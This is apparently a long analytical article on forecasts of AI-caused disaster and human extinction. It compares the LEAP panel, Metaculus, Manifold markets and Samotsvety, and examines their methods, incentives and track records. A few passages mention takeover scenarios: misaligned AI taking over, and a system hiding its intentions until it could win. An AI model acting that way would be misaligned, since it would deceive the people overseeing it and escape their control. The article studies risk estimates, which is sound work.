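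The institute corrects for this by weighting. If a group makes up 28% of the respondents and should make up 14%, each member's answer counts half as much, and everyone else's counts about a fifth more. The institute weights by several characteristics at once, including age, gender, education and continent, and gives the four types of expert equal weight. Murphy and colleagues report that weighting did not substantially change their results. But the first three waves were mostly about technical progress and the use of AI, and ties to effective altruism could well matter more when the question is about mass deaths. Weighting also can't help if, among people of the same age, job and affiliation, the worried ones were more willing to join.

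The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, and 60 of the 67 invited took part. The institute doesn't weight their answers.

To represent the public, it started with about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a paid survey platform. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population. The group resembles the country in age, income and party, but it's less clear that it does in temperament, since few Americans would spend half an hour on forecasting questions for $8.

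### A disaster with at least 50 deaths

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

This threshold is low compared with those for the other outcomes. One airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system would meet it. A catastrophe, as the forecasting studies define it, would have to kill about 16 million times as many people. The superforecasters' estimate of 70% here is therefore compatible with their median of 0.38% for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, since they seem to find serious accidents likely and the death of everyone very unlikely.

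Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. For a typical expert, that implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.50). Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

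Half of the panel's public put the chance of a deadly or hugely expensive AI disaster at 35% or more, and anyone who believes that has good reason to be concerned. This is consistent with the September 2026 polls, in which 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI's threat to human survival concerned them. The much higher estimates from experts and superforecasters need explaining.

Superforecasters were the most likely of the three groups to expect an AI disaster, but they were also the most hopeful about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in Wave 8, held in April and May 2026, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. People hold similar views about cars, which they find very useful even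 though cars kill many people every year. Optimism about AI therefore doesn't explain why the public was less likely than superforecasters to expect a disaster.

A better explanation is that the public expects AI to improve more slowly. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, reports that the public's median implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In Wave 8, the panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. People who expect weaker AI, and less use of it in power stations and armies, should expect fewer disasters from it.

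Careless answers don't seem to explain the slower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

Some of what worries people about AI also wouldn't count as a disaster of this kind. Two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which could do a lot of harm without killing 50 people in one event. The institute would have to ask its own panel a pollster's question about concern to find out how much each explanation matters.

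### A catastrophe if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The same wave covered a far worse outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panellists estimated its probability in two different futures. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

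| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's summary gives these medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters again gave higher estimates than experts or fell below them, as in 2022. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also criticizes the institute's summary of an earlier wave for omitting important detail from the full report.

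The question counts deaths, so a bloodless takeover would not qualify, and the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will overthrow humanity. In this wave, the institute also asked about political power held by people. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the world's ten largest economies, besides China and Russia, would be authoritarian by 2040. Voters in those countries would have lost control to other people, perhaps only temporarily.

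Even assuming rapid progress, the experts gave 10%, slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament with no assumption about the speed of progress. The choice of experts probably explains much of the difference. Many of the tournament's experts already worked on threats to humanity, while LEAP includes economists and think-tank researchers who may seldom have thought about such threats.

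Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and their median was 15% if AI progress was rapid. The institute divided each person's AI estimate by that person's total and found that the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. If the 2% estimate for AI in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%. Other causes then account for about 5% in both scenarios. These calculations from medians are rough, but they suggest that experts expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

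It isn't always clear which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If a general launched nuclear missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, one forecaster would call it an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear war. In their written reasons, experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it was becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others saw threats such as pandemics and wars as substantial dangers in their own right.

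Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

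### Combining the two forecasts

Neither 2% nor 10% is an overall estimate of the risk, because both are conditional forecasts. To get from them to an overall one, multiply the risk in each future by the chance of that future, then add the results:

overall risk = (chance of slow progress × risk if slow) + (chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid)

Imagine an economist and an engineer who both accept the experts' figures for 2100. The economist thinks there is an 80% chance of slow progress and a 20% chance of rapid progress. Her overall risk is

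0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 10% = 3.6%.

The engineer has the chances the other way round, which gives

0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.4%.

One estimate is more than twice the other only because the two people disagree about how fast AI will improve. They agree completely about how dangerous it would be in either future.

The institute also has a moderate scenario between these two. If the risk there were 5%, someone who put the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 30%, 50% and 20% would get an overall risk of 0.6% + 2.5% + 2%, or 5.1%. As long as the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk must be too, whatever the chances of each scenario.

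Factors other than speed could explain some or all of the fivefold difference between the scenarios. Rapid progress by 2030 would also suggest, for instance, that governments had chosen not to interfere. A forecaster who thinks weak government is the real danger would then give a higher risk in the rapid scenario, even if slowing AI down would achieve little by itself. Panellists' written reasons suggest that many did have speed in mind, but the estimates alone don't show how much of the difference is due to it.

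Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. At most one of those conditions will come true, so if progress is rapid, nobody will be able to check the $46 billion forecast.

### The misread scenario question

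The next step would be to use the panel's own probabilities for the scenarios, which the first LEAP report, in November 2025, seemed to contain. The average expert in that report gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With the figures above, and again assuming a 5% risk in the moderate scenario, the overall risk would be 5.3%.

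But the institute had asked the panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not to estimate each scenario's probability. The two figures can differ, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

Here are two invented panellists who would both have answered 23%:

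| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 5% | 40% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 80% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
| Expected share | 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% | 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 5% = 23% |

Maria thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to think it has happened even if it hasn't. Tom thinks it is quite likely, but expects half of his colleagues to deny it if it happens. His probability is eight times hers, yet they would appear to agree in the published result. The institute scored this question by squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome, so the right answer for both is a weighted average.

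The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found three versions of the question. The questionnaire asked for the share of panellists who would choose a scenario, a footnote in the report described the probability that panellists would choose it, and the main text gave the probability of the scenario itself. If the people who wrote the report had confused these, titotal argued, many respondents probably had too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

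A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and that there was no option for less progress. Anyone who expected AI to stall had to count that future as "slow". Starting the list with such capable machines may also have made fast progress seem more normal.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It had asked the question this way because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario has arrived, and a panel vote gives it an outcome to score the forecasts against. Karger also argued that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that, but pointed out that few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general,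 and that many readers would care most about this one.

As a remedy, titotal proposed asking people for their own probability first and for the panel's verdict separately. The institute had done something similar with reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament. The mistake doesn't affect Wave 9's conditional forecasts of catastrophe, which take a scenario as given, but it does mean readers have to supply their own weights to combine them.

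In Wave 8, the institute used the panel's verdict again but asked for a probability. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as an affordable AI system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Because 2050 is another conditional forecast, a person with those views would put the chance that the panel will agree by then at only 40% (0.80 × 0.50), and would reach 50% some years later.

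### How views changed between Waves 1 and 8

Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, they predicted how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Panellists spread 100% across the levels, which gives each person an average. They did it again nine months later, in Wave 8:

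| Mean expected level | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' views changed most, closing about half of their gap with the experts. In Wave 1 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, and by Wave 8 they most often chose "technology of the century". The public's views hardly changed, so they ended up further from the experts' views than before.

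These changes are modest given how much AI improved over the nine months. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times. Their average rose only slightly, but 15% rose by more than one level from their first answer and 11% fell by more than one, while 74% stayed within one level. The figures leave out about a third of the original experts and superforecasters, who had stopped answering by Wave 8 and whose views may have changed differently.

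The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do good or harm. A cure for every disease and the extinction of humanity could both be level 10. Someone who now expects AI to matter more may also have become more worried. An expert who accepts the Wave 9 medians of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 by moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress.

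## Forecasting sites and prediction markets

LEAP's organisers choose and pay their panel, but anyone can register on Metaculus or Manifold, two websites where people forecast events of all kinds. In October 2025 Metaculus users put the chance that humans would go extinct by 2100, from any cause, at 1%. In June 2026 Manifold traders put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 14%. The two crowds disagree, because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The sites' methods probably explain part of the gap. Both reward accurate forecasts, but neither can reward a correct forecast of human extinction.

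### How the sites combine forecasts

A Metaculus user enters a probability and can change it later. According to AI Impacts' comparison of the two sites, users compete for reputation, which depends on their scores, rather than for money. The displayed "community prediction" is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and it can hide a worried minority. In October 2024, 70 users had answered *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Their mean was 13.2%, but the page showed the median, 1%. Metaculus has also calculated a separate figure that gives more weight to users with a good record.

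Manifold is a prediction market where traders use play money, called mana, to buy "yes" or "no" shares on whether an event will happen. Each share pays one mana if its answer turns out to be correct. When a "yes" share costs 0.13 mana, the site reports a 13% chance. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy "yes" shares, which raises the price, and can expect a profit if she is right. Larger bets move the price more, so one trader who bets a lot can outweigh dozens who bet little.

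### What Metaculus users forecast

| Metaculus question | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| "Will humans go extinct before 2100?" | 1%, July 2019 | 1%, October 2025 (about 1,800 forecasters) |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 30%, October 2024 | 33%, October 2025 (413) |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" be the cause? | 35%, September 2024 (368) | 25%, June 2026 (468) |
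| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it cut the population by 95% or more? | 68%, October 2024 (226) | 45%, December 2024 (241) |
| "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" | 2%, early 2025 | 2%, October 2025 (76) |

The question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* has been open on Metaculus since 2017. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists a median forecast of 1% and a mean of 8% in July 2019. The median was still 1% in October 2025, after the release of ChatGPT and several generations of better models. Individual forecasts vary far more, with the middle half ranging from 0.1% to 8% in January 2025.

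Questions that split catastrophe by cause moved more. Another user, Tamay, began the *Ragnarök Question Series* in October 2018, and a forum post by the series' creator, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, combines the answers into a probability for each cause. "Near extinction" means a catastrophe that also cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years. These were the figures in September 2023, weighted by forecasters' records:

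| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology or engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | Not given |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geo-engineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Other | 1.52% | 0.13% |

AI accounts for more than nine-tenths of the risk of near extinction in the table. Both AI figures had roughly doubled from 3.06% and 1.56% in June 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between and probably contributed, because the figure for biotechnology fell over the same period. But two readings 15 months apart can't show which news mattered, or whether existing users changed their minds or new users made higher forecasts.

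Forecasts on Metaculus did not keep rising as AI advanced. Users put the probability that AI would be the cause, if a catastrophe occurred, at 35% in September 2024 and about 40% in early 2025. The forecast had fallen to 25% by August 2025 and was also 25% in June 2026.

The question about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be was even less stable. The median on Tamay's question was 68% in October 2024, and by late December Metaculus showed 45%, although only 15 more people had answered. A quarter of the forecasts were below 13% and a quarter above 86%. With opinion this divided, few forecasts lie near the middle, so a handful of new ones can move the median a long way.

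### Similar questions with different answers

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post by someone who usually trusts these sites, criticises their extinction figures for contradicting one another. Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 at the time, yet the site's Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Weighting forecasters by their track records cut the second figure to 3.66%, less than a third of the unweighted one.

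The gap between extinction and near extinction is easier to defend. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, and Metaculus users gave only a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below that number. A rough calculation joins the separate forecasts, using 27% for AI's share of the blame in October 2025:

0.33 (catastrophe) × 0.27 (caused by AI) × 0.45 (at least 95% die) × 0.22 (extinction follows) = 0.009, or 0.9%.

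That is close to the 1% that users gave when asked about extinction directly. The creator of the Manifold market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* multiplied five forecasts from a different set of Metaculus questions, starting with a 50% chance of a weak form of AGI by 2027, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI this decade. At the time, Metaculus users gave only a 1.4% chance of extinction from any cause this century.

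Some differences in wording matter less than they seem to. In October 2025, the 76 forecasters on lbiii's question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, put the chance at 2%. The figure for jzima's question, on extinction from any cause, was 1% that month. Both figures could be right if about half of the disasters that count in lbiii's question left survivors until 2100. But *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an early 2025 comparison of the two sites, cites research in which the median estimate of the smallest population a species needs to survive was 4,169, so humanity might not last long at that size. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the questions attracted different people, since jzima's had over 20 times as many forecasters.

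### What Manifold traders forecast

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* found two very similar Manifold markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one created by Yudkowsky and priced at 13%, the other created by a user called Martin Randall and priced at 5%. Markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. By June 2026, the market "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100" was at 14% with 814 traders, according to the page for its creator, Dillard.

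If these prices were probabilities, there would be almost no danger between 2060 and 2150. Anyone who believed the 13% for 2030 would have to think humanity was safe for the following 120 years. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that forecasters do consider a disaster between 2060 and 2150 unlikely. It is at least as plausible that the deadline barely affects the price because traders gain so little by correcting the price.

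### Why nobody can win a bet on doom

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and someone offers her a "yes" share that pays $1 for 3 cents. If the event is an election result, she should buy. The share is worth 10 cents to her on average, so she expects to gain 7 cents. If the event is human extinction, the possible results are:

| Her bet | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
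|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for 3 cents | Loses 3 cents | Nobody is left to pay or collect |
| "No" for 97 cents | Gains 3 cents | Nobody is left to pay or collect |

If she holds "yes" to the end, she loses her 3 cents whatever happens. "No" gains 3 cents in every future in which she could spend it, and that would be just as true if she put the risk at 60%. Traders who care only about the payout should therefore keep buying "no" until the price of "yes" is close to zero. (There are odd exceptions. The creator of the Manifold market on extinction notes that if every human had been uploaded to a computer, no biological humans would remain and "yes" bettors could still collect.)

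The long wait for a payout, by contrast, discourages people from buying "no". Someone who buys "no" for 97 cents at the end of 2026 and collects $1 at the start of 2100 earns about 0.04% a year. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, her 97 cents would grow to about $17. Buying "no" makes financial sense for her only if it costs less than 6 cents, which means a "yes" price above 94 cents. When the "yes" price is between zero and 94 cents, neither side has a financial reason to buy and hold, so the price could be almost anywhere in that range.

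Markets with shorter deadlines have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a bettor can earn a 4% annual return elsewhere, "no" in a five-year market is worth buying only when "yes" costs more than about 18 cents. Both of the 2030 prices from early 2025, 13% and 5%, were below that.

Play money gives traders even less reason to be accurate. Manifold's traders can't withdraw their mana, so they lose little by backing an opinion they would never stake their savings on. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user who writes about these markets, points out that even people who would win by betting "no" can earn higher yearly returns in the site's many markets that end sooner. He thinks these long-running markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a comment on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, though nobody knows what population the traders represent.

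Markets normally correct contradictions because traders can profit from them. For example, suppose "yes" costs 8 cents for extinction by AI and 5 cents for extinction from any cause. Buying "no" on the first and "yes" on the second costs 97 cents and should always pay at least $1. But nobody would be alive to collect on the "yes" share after extinction, so the trade is no better than buying "no" alone and waiting. This kind of contradiction appeared on Manifold, where the market probability of extinction from any cause was lower than that of extinction by AI. The market's creator blamed the incentives and people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one. The same tendency may have affected AI researchers' answers to the control question.

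### The same problem with reputation scores

Replacing money with points doesn't remove the difficulty. Take a simple scoring rule in which a forecaster who answers p gets a penalty of p² if humanity survives and (1 − p)² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the risk is 10% can compare an honest answer with an answer of 0%:

| Answer | Average penalty if both outcomes count | Average penalty if only survival counts |
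|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| 0% | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0 |

An honest forecast gets the lower penalty only if someone is around to record the bad outcome. A Metaculus user joked that the best strategy on the 2100 question was therefore to enter the lowest possible number.

In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one person replied that the incentive to score well hardly matters for questions about 2100, because the forecaster will almost certainly be dead by then. Another commenter put the chance that Metaculus would still exist at 6%, the chance that the user would be alive at 1%, and the chance that a living user would still care at 15%, which multiply to about 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh such an unlikely reward. The incentive is more worrying for questions that end in 2030, when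 most users will be alive and may still care about their scores.

But the reply also means users have almost no reason to be careful in their forecasts for 2100. A forecaster who enters 1% after thinking for ten seconds will never lose points that matter to her. Linch, another forum user, thinks a single comment of his may have changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

### Ways around the problem

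Yudkowsky designed his 2030 market to close before anyone knows the answer. If humanity survives until 2027, the site cancels the market and returns everyone's stakes. Until then, traders who expect alarm to grow can try to profit by buying "yes" and selling after the price rises. The weakness is that traders are betting on each other's opinions, just as participants in reciprocal scoring predict other forecasters' answers. If everyone expects the price to stay at 13%, nobody has a reason to move it, even if the real risk is 1% or 50%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* adds that Yudkowsky's market may attract people who share his views, which could explain why its price was higher than Randall's.

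People who expect a disaster can bet on it through a loan, which gives them the money before the disaster happens. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Caplan is repaid, he will earn about 5.5% a year above inflation.

Such terms are hard to turn into a probability. This loan breaks even at a 50% chance of doom for a borrower who values money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, but at about 27% for one who would normally pay 3% a year above inflation to have money sooner. Large loans are also risky because the lender has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay them. And a person who expects the world to end can often borrow from a bank instead, without having to find someone who disagrees.

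Other proposals have people bet on smaller or earlier events than doom, so that winners can still collect. Scrooge McDuck created a series of markets on whether AI would kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on before 2029 by acting maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. He reasons that plagues and wars become rarer in a fairly regular way as they get larger, so the odds of moderate disasters can help estimate the odds of enormous ones. This may not work for an AI takeover, because a system that hid its intentions until it could win would cause no moderate disasters first.

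The markets were also too small to be reliable. In early 2025 the price was 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, although the higher toll can't be more likely than the lower one. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. Another Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, estimates the chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 if certain earlier events happen. The estimate was 66% if there is an AI catastrophe before 2050 and the response is insufficient, and 4% if the response is good enough, but only two people had traded.

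More traders would help with that, but they wouldn't strengthen the weak connection between short-term questions and human survival. Karger and colleagues suggest using groups of early warning signs, each closely linked to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs. Such signs are hard to find. Even the best short-term question from the 2023 project with sceptics and worried forecasters would barely have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

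The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* level of risk stood at 38% with 17 traders. In 2100, its creator plans to ask experts, possibly including superintelligent AI systems, what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or something worse by 2075. Traders would have to wait until then for their mana. The experts would all live in a world that had survived, which could easily make the risk look smaller than it was.

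### Samotsvety

A simpler approach than rewarding forecasts of doom is to ask people who have done well on other forecasting questions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* criticized the lack of a trustworthy combined forecast, and a commenter recommended Samotsvety, a small team with excellent results in forecasting competitions. In September 2022 the team published an estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

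Samotsvety's forecast is 25 times the 1% that superforecasters gave for Carlsmith's six-step chain in May 2023. It covered another 30 years and included losses of control that weren't existential catastrophes. The superforecasters thought a loss of control probably wouldn't be one. Those differences can explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Samotsvety's members chose to work together, and several are active in effective altruism, so they may share assumptions about AI that other skilled forecasters don't.

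## How accurate these groups have been so far

If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament will have come slightly closer to the truth about AI than the AI experts. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI left a 99.62% chance that it wouldn't happen, and the experts' 3% left 97%. Survival would therefore favour the lower forecast by

0.9962 ÷ 0.97 = 1.03 to 1.

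If humanity survived, a reader who started with no preference between the experts' 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38% would end up 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters' figure. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would have to see about 112 humanities face the same danger and all survive. Extinction would favour the experts' figure by almost 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Bigger disagreements are nearly as hard to settle. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, yet reaching 2100 without one would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

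Short-term forecasts are easier to check, and many have now resolved. But most of them are about how capable AI would become, and very few are about harm.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

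| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that assumes the results were independent. All four probably happened mainly because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so odds of about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single result, are a safer reading. Even that is much stronger evidence about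 the forecasters than survival to 2100 would provide, though it concerns their grasp of AI progress, not of extinction.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate. Some of that success may come from a general tendency to expect technology to move fast.

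Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so a typical member of that group would have ranked about 97th out of 100 participants.

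The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's guess on ordinary questions. But a median can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and on the AI tests most people were wrong in the same direction.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The medians may have done slightly better than "no change" but not better than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Neither method is useful for forecasting human extinction, because "no change" always gives it a 0% chance and there are no past human extinctions from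 which to extend a trend.

### Whether the better forecasters worry more

The organisers had hoped to use short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

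So forecasters' accuracy in the tournament doesn't support either low or high estimates of extinction. The result also weakens the idea that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk because they had better judgment. If that were the reason, people who predicted actual events well should also have given lower estimates, but they didn't.

Accuracy may still be relevant. With only 38 questions, several of them closely related, luck makes up a good part of anyone's score and can hide a real link between accuracy and extinction forecasts. The participants were also a select group. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, though it matters a great deal to who becomes a professional. Similarly, forecasting skill might matter for judging extinction risk even if differences in skill among the tournament's participants don't.

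The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about nuclear weapons, climate and biology. Someone could have done well overall by predicting that hydrogen would stay expensive, while being badly wrong about language models. Accuracy on AI questions alone could be linked to worry about AI without affecting the overall correlation, but there were too few AI questions to test this with any confidence.

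Among the public, the college graduates who answered in percentages gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction, which lies between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts. Excluding the graduates for poor forecasting would therefore not narrow the disagreement between those two groups.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have a longer record, because AI Impacts has been asking them since 2016 to predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

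The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21 (lower is better), only a little better than always answering 50%, but their timing was about right. They had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and Levermore, who counted only milestones that someone had publicly reached, judged that ten had happened. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put each one 1.5 times nearer.

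The forecasts from summer 2022 look worse. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post about the same analysis, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT had within months reached several milestones that researchers had put about five years away, and that at least one milestone had clearly been reached before the survey came out. The reader concluded that the 2016 group had just been lucky. It may have been, since most of the milestones depended on the same technology, so one good or bad guess about it would make a whole list of forecasts look good or bad.

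Grace and colleagues report that the researchers' date for a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. In the next survey, about fourteen months later, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. People who forecast consistently can't know in advance which way they will revise a forecast, because if they knew, they would revise it straight away. Such a large change in so short a time is therefore a sign that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised the researchers badly.

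The researchers' forecasts for individual tasks hardly changed. The expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their expectations about specific tasks.

The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half named the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and their answers averaged 17 years from 2023. The other half gave the chance of this happening by certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The headline date of 2047 combines these two forecasts, 2040 and 2057, so how accurate it proves will depend partly on how the survey team chose to ask the question.

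### The Riemann hypothesis

In the 2023 survey, researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the survey was done. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

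The proof may not strictly count as the researchers' milestone, because they were asked about AI that works from a list of problems "without more input from humans". In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. It would also be unfair to judge the survey by its worst miss, because it covered 39 tasks, including wiring a new house, and a proper score would have to include those that AI achieves later than predicted.

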